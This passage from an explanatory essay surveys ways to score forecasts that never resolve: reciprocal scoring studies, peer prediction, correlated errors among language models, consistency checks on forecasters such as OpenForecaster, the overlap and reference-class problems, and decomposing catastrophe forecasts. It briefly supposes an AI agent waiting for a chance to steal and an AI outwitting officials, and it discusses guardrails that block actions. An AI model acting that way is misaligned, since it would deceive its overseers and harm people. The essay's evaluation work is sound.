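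The method can also discourage people from using information that only they have. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article will do better by ignoring it if the other team has probably missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The person who finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

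### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final sample to three groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they went to people drawn at random. The 17 superforecasters competed separately for prizes based on the outcomes.

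The table shows the median person's error on a scale where the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so lower is better:

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control condition on both measures. It was statistically indistinguishable from Brier scoring on best guesses and slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03). The second measure is hard to interpret because it adds up the squared distances between the outcome and a person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile estimates, so people can get the best expected score by giving the same number for all five.

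Lehmann objects that these participants were predicting a panel of experts whom they had good reason to trust, so the study doesn't test two teams that have only each other to predict. The superforecasters' own prizes also depended on outcomes, which wouldn't be possible on a question that never resolves. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding than people recruited online, and that experts may hold back private information.

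The second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen people who had excelled at forecasting. In the summer of 2020, they spent two weeks forecasting US deaths from COVID-19 with no new policy and under each of 13 policies (11 single measures and two bundles). The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts favored a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, implying it would save more than 40,000 lives that year. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last.

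Nobody can score those effects, but the forecasts without a new policy were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The estimated effects could still be right if the same error affected the forecasts with and without each policy, but agreement between the teams doesn't show that it did.

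Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. Both the forecasts and the research suggested that banning only large gatherings would do little. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Lehmann regards this second study as a demonstration of how to use the method, since there are no outcomes to test it against.

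### Peer prediction, truth serums and self-resolving markets

Peer prediction is an older agreement method. In Lehmann's example, a journal editor asks several reviewers about an article and rewards each for how well their verdict predicts another's. The editor has to know how often reviewers approve articles and how a reviewer's opinion of an article should change their expectation of another reviewer's. It is an equilibrium for all reviewers to be honest, but also for all of them to reject every article. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and others, players who repeated a simple game of this kind soon settled on false reports that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more truthful.

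The Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Prelec in 2004, doesn't require the organizer to know these things in advance. People give their own answer and predict how everyone else's answers will divide, and they are rewarded if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. If people take their own opinion as evidence of what others think, they should expect the group to underestimate how common it is, so they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as others do too. Lehmann points out that most experimenters merely told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring, and that this often helped. In one experiment, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, 47% when they were also told that honesty would earn them the most, and 44% when they really had to give the money. Such results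 show the effect of the announcement but provide little evidence for the scoring rule.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one after another. After each forecast the market closes with some probability, and the organizer pays all but a few participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. The final forecast is used in place of the true answer because the last person has seen the earlier forecasts and is better informed. Lehmann reviews two experiments on similar markets. In the first, the markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did, but so few participants passed a comprehension test that many may not have understood how the two kinds of market differed. In the second, which had 78 participants, the markets did no better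 than chance on yes-or-no questions.

Developers could use agreement to train world models, for example by rewarding two models for predicting each other's answers. Both models could then get a perfect score by answering 0% to every question. Scoring one of the models against outcomes would prevent this only on questions that resolve.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

Agreement between two models is better evidence when their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company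 agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement on legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

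Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, since models that all gave the correct answer would be marked wrong together. The questions also had known answers, and models may share more or fewer errors when they forecast. But these results make it unsafe to treat the answers of several language models as independent evidence.

Suppose two world models share an error of typically 15 percentage points on some kind of question, and each also has an independent error of typically 5 points. Their forecasts will typically differ by about 7 points (5 × √2), although each is off by about 16 (√(15² + 5²)). Averaging 100 such models would remove nearly all of the independent error but leave the shared 15 points.

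Scoring by agreement can also penalize a better model. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this overrated models less accurate than the grader and underrated more accurate ones. A new world model that corrected an error that all earlier models made would lose points for disagreeing with them.

### Inconsistent probabilities and sure profits

Consistency scores need only one forecaster. The model that gives 80% to the statement that the hospital's software has a flaw and 30% to the statement that it has none is inconsistent, because the two probabilities add up to 110%. Anyone willing to bet at these odds would pay 80 cents for a contract worth $1 if there is a flaw, and 30 cents for one worth $1 if there isn't. A trader could sell both contracts to that person for $1.10, owe $1 whether or not there is a flaw, and be sure of a 10-cent profit. If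 the two probabilities added up to 100%, no combination of bets on them would guarantee a profit.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a score. They calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a market that pays according to the log score. If the forecaster gives p to a statement and q to its opposite, this profit is

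−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The first measure is zero when p + q = 1, and about 0.013 for 80% and 30%. The sum is also ten points off 100% for 50% and 60%, which score 0.010, and for 89% and 1%, which score 0.057. The scores differ because the measure penalizes a ten-point error more near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the answers with those of an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts how often each event occurs.

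They apply both measures to ten rules, listed in the table below. To see whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, they tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from prediction platforms and news articles that had resolved by August 2024. Forecasters that came closer to satisfying the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The rule for a statement and its opposite was a much weaker guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

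Over all ten rules, the profit measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier scores. Some of this correlation exists because better models tend to do better at both tasks. Error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations with the same Brier scores that were not much lower, at 0.55 and 0.38.

### OpenForecaster before and after training

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and combined them into 3,000 consistency checks. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used these checks on OpenForecaster, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that they had trained on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training rewarded accuracy and calibration on known outcomes, but not consistency. These are the average violations before and after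 training, where lower is better:

| Rule | Profit measure | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.043 → 0.063 | 0.198 → 0.271 |
| P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.030 → 0.020 | 0.157 → 0.131 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.010 → 0.003 | 0.048 → 0.029 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.033 → 0.025 | 0.205 → 0.187 |
| P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.016 → 0.004 | 0.063 → 0.037 |
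| P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.094 → 0.120 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.040 → 0.027 | 0.234 → 0.202 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.039 → 0.033 | 0.227 → 0.222 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.036 → 0.035 | 0.256 → 0.258 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.041 → 0.034 | 0.240 → 0.195 |

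Most violations fell, but OpenForecaster became less consistent by both measures on the simplest rule, that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%. Its average violation rose to about 0.063, the same as that of a forecaster that gave every statement 50% and its opposite 74%. Only a small share of the training questions asked for a yes or no, which may have contributed to the increase. On the frequentist measure, violations of the "or" rule also rose, as did violations of the rule with three events, though only slightly.

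Averaged over all ten rules, violations fell by 15% on the profit measure and 4% on the frequentist one. The article's main text gives reductions of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results don't support those figures.

### Consistent and wrong

A model that gives a catastrophe a 2% probability and its absence 98% satisfies the first rule, even if the real risk is 20%. Adding more rules doesn't fix this, because any set of probabilities that comes from a single distribution over possible worlds satisfies all ten. In the precursor example, the version with an overall risk of 7.4% and the one with 0.74% are both consistent.

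A model with no information can do well on consistency checks by always answering 50%, which satisfies all but the seventh, eighth and ninth of the ten rules in the table. Paleka and colleagues plausibly expect that a forecaster would need a consistent world model to do well on many different checks, though a consistent but inaccurate one would do just as well.

Inconsistency is more informative than agreement. If a model gives a catastrophe a 2% probability and its absence 90%, the two add up to 92% instead of 100%, so at least one is wrong by four points or more. This check works without an outcome, but it doesn't identify which number is wrong.

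Repairing the inconsistency doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts a language model's answers to related questions to remove the sure profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or in Brier scores. Developers who trained a world model to be consistent could therefore weaken the correlation between consistency and accuracy that had made consistency look useful.

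### The transfer problem returns

Researchers validate agreement and consistency scores on questions that resolve. The questions in Karger and colleagues' first study resolved in less than four weeks, and Paleka and colleagues measured correlations with Brier scores on questions that resolved within months. Using either score to judge a forecast about 2100 assumes that its relationship to accuracy still holds for such distant questions. The evaluator has no evidence for this assumption, just as they had none that accuracy on scored questions carries over to unscored ones.

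The new assumption may sometimes be easier to defend. For example, if models tend to share errors because they learned from the same texts, an evaluator could check how much less they agree when trained on different texts. But measuring how agreement relates to truth still requires questions with known answers.

Lehmann has another objection to testing substitute scores on old forecasting tournaments. The forecasters expected to be scored on outcomes, and might have answered differently if they had expected to be scored on agreement. The same problem arises if developers test a substitute score on a world model trained on outcomes and then use that score to train the next model.

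### What the substitutes add for each kind of question

Agreement among forecasters can provide a provisional score for questions that resolve late. Lehmann describes a method by Atanasov and others that combines Brier scores on resolved questions with agreement scores on open ones. In data from two tournaments, this method identified skilled forecasters sooner than past results alone. However, the agreement scores worked much better in one tournament than in the other, and the method's advantage shrank as more questions resolved. Consistency checks can compare forecasts for different dates, since an event can't be less likely to happen by 2050 than by 2030. The questions that resolve by 2028 will also show whether models that are more consistent today are more accurate over several years.

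When checking every answer would take too many resources, random audits are better than scoring by agreement, but agreement can help to plan them. Suppose two models agree on 900 of 1,000 claims. An evaluator could audit a random 50 of those 900 and a random 50 of the other 100, then weight the results to account for the different audit rates. This would put more of the budget into claims where at least one model must be wrong, and would also estimate how often both models are wrong.

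Consistency links a conditional forecast, which may never resolve, to other forecasts that will. If a condition has a 2% chance of occurring and an outcome has a 50% chance given that condition, the chance of both is 1%. A scorer can check forecasts of "both" whether or not the condition occurs. But forecasts of 10% for the outcome given the condition and 0.2% for both would be equally consistent, and a scorer would need hundreds of similar questions to tell 1% from 0.2%. The consistency rules also apply to observing a condition rather than bringing it about, so the calibrated forecasts that made mask mandates look harmful would pass.

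With reciprocal scoring, we can ask people directly about the effect of an intervention, or about a past that didn't happen, and give them a reason to think carefully about it. Consistency can rule out some counterfactual answers. If a model accepts the two recovery rates in the earlier drug trial, an answer that only 20% of patients recover because of the drug would be inconsistent, but any answer from 30% to 50% would be consistent.

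Substitute scores remove the incentive to report a zero probability of catastrophe, because the scorer can calculate them before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen, as in the existential-risk tournament. But someone has to choose whose forecasts to score against. For an AI catastrophe, a world model would score best by reporting 20% if the reference were the concerned group's median, and 0.12% if it were the skeptics' median.

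## How the description of a question changes what it overlaps with

Whether an unscored question overlaps with scored ones depends on how the evaluator describes it. Take the forecast about the hospital's records software, and suppose that a world model's record holds 5,000 scored questions:

| Description | Scored questions that fit it |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no question | 5,000 |
| A question about software | 600 |
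| A question about a security flaw in software | 150 |
| A question about a security flaw in hospital software | 12 |
| The exact wording of the hospital question | 0 |

Under the first description, every question overlaps with every other. Under the last, every question is unique.

To apply the record to the hospital forecast, the evaluator must assume that the model errs in the same way on everything that fits the description. Under the first description, the model would have to be as well calibrated on security flaws as on rain and elections, which is hard to believe. The assumption is plausible under the fourth description, but that description covers only 12 outcomes. If the model gave 80% in all 12 cases, the share of true statements would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

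The assumption is about the model's errors, not about how often the event happens. Even if flaws were twice as common in hospital software as in banking software, the model's record on banking software would still be useful, as long as its forecasts allowed for the difference.

### What each added feature costs

Statisticians face the same trade-off when they estimate a treatment's effect from records of people who chose whether to take it. They need versions of the two assumptions behind the exact results for selective labels. Among people with the same recorded features, the choice must be as good as random, and each option must have some chance of being chosen. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that adding features usually makes the first assumption more credible and the second less credible. With enough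 features, one can predict almost exactly who took the treatment. Similarly, a detailed enough description of a question reveals whether it belongs to the scored set.

They also show how demanding overlap becomes. Suppose that half of all questions enter the record, and that every description has a scoring probability between 10% and 90%. If a description consists of p independent features, each measured in standard deviations, the average gap between scored and unscored questions is at most

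2.67/√p.

The limit is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. Two sets of questions can therefore overlap on a long description only if they look almost the same on most features. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement for studies that rely on records of people's own choices, though random audits meet it by design. The limit is looser when the features are highly correlated.

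An evaluator could instead discard the questions without overlap, which statisticians call trimming, but D'Amour and colleagues show that this may leave very few questions. If a program can tell scored from unscored questions by their descriptions and is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the questions have a scoring probability between 10% and 90%. The evaluator would have to discard the remaining questions, at least 90% of the total, and the results would apply only to those kept.

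Overlap is needed only on the features that affect the model's errors, as with the three-month and three-year rain forecasts. But scores from inside the support can't confirm which features matter outside it.

### Two descriptions that fit the same record

Dropping features until overlap appears can lead an evaluator badly astray. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, illustrate this with a small example that has two features. Here is a version for software audits, in which a world model has given 80% to the claim that each program has a flaw:

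| Programs | Length | Programming language | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 audited | Short | Old | 80% |
| 100 audited | Long | New | 50% |
| 100 not audited | Short | New | Unknown |
| 100 not audited | Long | Old | Unknown |

The unaudited programs overlap fully with the audited ones if the evaluator describes programs only by language or only by length, but not at all if the description includes both. The model appears well calibrated on old languages when programs are described by language, and overconfident on long programs when they are described by length. Both descriptions fit the audits perfectly. For the hospital's software, which is long and (let's suppose) in an old language, the language description suggests that the 80% is about right, while the length description suggests that it should be 50%.

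More audits of the same two kinds of program wouldn't help. In the original example, both features give the right answer in every case with a known answer, but in the new cases one is always right and the other is always wrong. A description that works for both sets of cases does exist, as Johansson and colleagues stress, but no one can identify it from the data.

They also show that a coarse description can fail even when scored and unscored questions with the same full description have the same chance of a yes. The two sets may contain different proportions of the cases that the coarse description groups together, such as the weather and software questions that shared a row of the calibration table.

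To choose between describing programs by length and by language, the evaluator could audit a few long programs in old languages. If that isn't possible, knowing why the model is overconfident would help. For example, if its training data contained little about the new language, that would be a reason to choose language.

### The reference-class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem. A reference class is the group of cases whose frequency one uses to estimate the probability of a single case. The same case belongs to many groups with different frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem also arise for accounts that don't define probability as a frequency.

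Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give the example of a life insurer who wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer considers only people identical to her in every way, the reference class is empty. The insurer can relax this requirement in many ways, and each can give a different death rate.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but there may be no single narrowest class. In another of their examples, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, and only ten of them paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he paid is 1% if we class him with the whole crowd, 90% with the scouts and 67% with the Canadians. (Strictly, these counts prove that Alfred paid, because nine scouts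 and two Canadians add up to ten people only if one person is both. With 11 paying visitors, the puzzle works.)

Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't settle the right class for one person, but they show that the problem shrinks when models make many predictions. Suppose two models match the average outcome in every group the evaluator has checked, yet often disagree by more than five percentage points. The evaluator splits these disagreements by which model's forecast is higher and takes the larger set. The models' average forecasts for that set differ by more than five points, so at least one must miss the true average by more than 2.5. Correcting that model on those cases improves its Brier score. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, repeating this soon produces two models that mostly agree. Ignoring constant factors, about 34,000 sampled cases would bring two fairly good models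 within five points of each other 95% of the time. This number doesn't depend on how many features describe each case.

When outcomes are plentiful, an evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose one description. But the method requires outcomes from the cases where the models disagree, so it can't reconcile two world models that disagree about actions a guardrail always blocks, or about how likely a pandemic is to destroy society.

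### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have no usable reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main sources of uncertainty.

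They concede that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct reference class. Coin tosses are at one end of their spectrum. For car accidents, they suggest that the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are further along the spectrum, followed by extinction caused by AI.

They apply the same argument to track records. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't take the prediction more seriously because of that record. In the terms used here, the two questions overlap only under a description so coarse that nobody would expect the forecaster to be equally accurate on both.

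Narayanan and Kapoor quote a good reply from Tetlock, who points out that Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be described as a possible failed negotiation, withdrawal from an international agreement or forced change of currency. They answer that even such events are far less unusual than extinction from AI. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of giving probabilities to unique events, but object to basing policy on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

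A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. This is a fair objection to that claim, but it doesn't make any of the estimates more reliable.

Another part of their argument goes too far. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly, while G never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts for F's logarithmic score to be reliably better than G's, and about a trillion for its Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tiny risks.

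This is true of average scores, but a calibration table would show much sooner that G is miscalibrated. The events to which G gives exactly 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. Among 2,000 such events, about ten would happen instead of the expected 20. If the true probability were 1%, so few would happen only about 1% of the time. These forecasts make up 1% of G's total, so G would need to make about 200,000 forecasts to produce 2,000 of them. None of those 2,000 events would be an extinction, though, so their relevance again depends on the description.

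Lacking a reference class is a matter of degree, so the argument also has to be made separately for each part of an extinction forecast. A reference class that doesn't help forecast the whole event may still help forecast one of its parts.

### LawZero's mechanism-sharing requirement

Bengio and colleagues look for overlap in the causes of events. Under Requirement 3.32 of their 2026 paper, every variable about the future must have the same causal mechanism as some variable about the past. A mechanism here is a rule that determines whether a statement is true, given its causes and some random noise. For example, rain in Montreal on January 1st, 2030 could follow the same rule as rain on an earlier day, with different air pressure and humidity as inputs. The requirement formalizes the assumption that causal laws don't change over time.

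If a model meets this requirement, even an unprecedented event, such as the spread of a new kind of virus, has something in common with the past. Someone who rejects every reference class for the whole event might still accept one for each mechanism behind it.

But even when the future shares a mechanism with the past, the data may not show how that mechanism behaves in new conditions. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, and its records include cases where one or two failed but never all three. One possible rule is that a virus escapes whenever all three fail. Another is that the building's ventilation would still contain it. Both rules fit every past case, and either could apply unchanged to the future. The forecast then depends on the prior, as it does for the agent that may be waiting for a chance to steal.

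The paper's definition of past variables also includes possible hidden causes of the data, so a future event could share its mechanism with something nobody ever measured.

The requirement to reuse mechanisms is most credible at the level of physics, but nobody can forecast a war by tracking particles. A practical model would need higher-level mechanisms, such as how governments respond to threats. Such a mechanism may have worked the same way for a century and still fail when the threat is an AI system that can outwit every official. A model required to reuse it could then make overconfident forecasts. Choosing a level of description thus involves the same trade-off as choosing features.

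Requirement 3.11 offers some protection because, under it, at least one of the causal models the system considers must be correct. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the models can be of any length and written in natural language, mathematics and computer code. But they also propose a prior that strongly favors short descriptions. If the correct account of an unprecedented event is long, it may start with very little probability and gain none until the event happens.

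### Dividing a forecast into steps

An evaluator can also divide a forecast into steps and describe each one separately. Here is an invented version for the forecast that a pandemic will destroy organized society:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| A new virus starts spreading between people | 0.5 |
| It reaches every continent | 0.4 |
| It kills at least 1% of the people it infects | 0.2 |
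| Organized society collapses worldwide | Between 0.001 and 0.1 |

Past epidemics provide scorable questions for the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 0.04. The last step has no precedent, and including estimates of its probability puts the overall probability between 0.00004 and 0.004, a 100-fold range.

Better scores on the first three steps would hardly narrow this range. If each of the three probabilities could be off by a fifth in either direction, their product would lie between about 0.02 and 0.07, and the overall probability between about 0.00002 and 0.007, a factor of about 340. Knowing the first three probabilities exactly would reduce this to a factor of 100, all from the last step.

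The later steps also have fewer outcomes, because each is conditional on those before it. Out of 1,000 similar chains, about 500 would test the second step, 200 the third, and 40 the last.

Still, the division shows what the evaluator has to argue about. A good record on epidemics supports the estimate of 0.04 and, as with other precursors, an upper limit on the risk from this route. Dividing the last step further would help only if someone could score a part that contains some of the uncertainty, such as whether power companies could keep running with a third of their staff missing.

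Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction for AI. They think skill at forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones. But when they read forecasters' explanations from the 2022 existential-risk tournament, they found no quantitative models, especially for how likely powerful AI was to lead to disaster.

### The kinds of question compared

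Each overlap in the fourth column depends on a description that leaves something out, such as the horizon, the size of the disaster or the predicted risk.

| Kind of question | When someone can score it | Does scoring depend on the answer? | What overlaps with it | What could create more overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | After the deadline, if the forecast and the data survive | Not if the scorer waits for the deadline and the data survive either way | Questions on the same subject with shorter horizons | Waiting, or backtests of models with old knowledge cutoffs |
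| Too costly | When someone pays for an audit | Not if the audits are random and the budget covers both answers | Claims that have a chance of an audit | Random audits that include expensive claims |
| Conditional | Only if the condition occurs | Not for what follows the condition, but often for what it causes | Similar cases in which the condition occurred | Lotteries between options, and records of what decision-makers knew |
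| Counterfactual | Never, unless testers can rerun the case | There is no outcome for it to depend on | Average results for similar people or cases | Randomized trials, stored copies and simulators |
| Catastrophe without survivors | Only if the catastrophe doesn't happen | Completely | Smaller disasters, near misses and precursors | Evidence that large and small disasters share a mechanism |
| Harm from a blocked action | Never, while the guardrail blocks it | Indirectly, because the guardrail blocks actions it predicts to be harmful | Released actions with lower predicted risks | Random releases where the harm is tolerable, and tests on disconnected copies |
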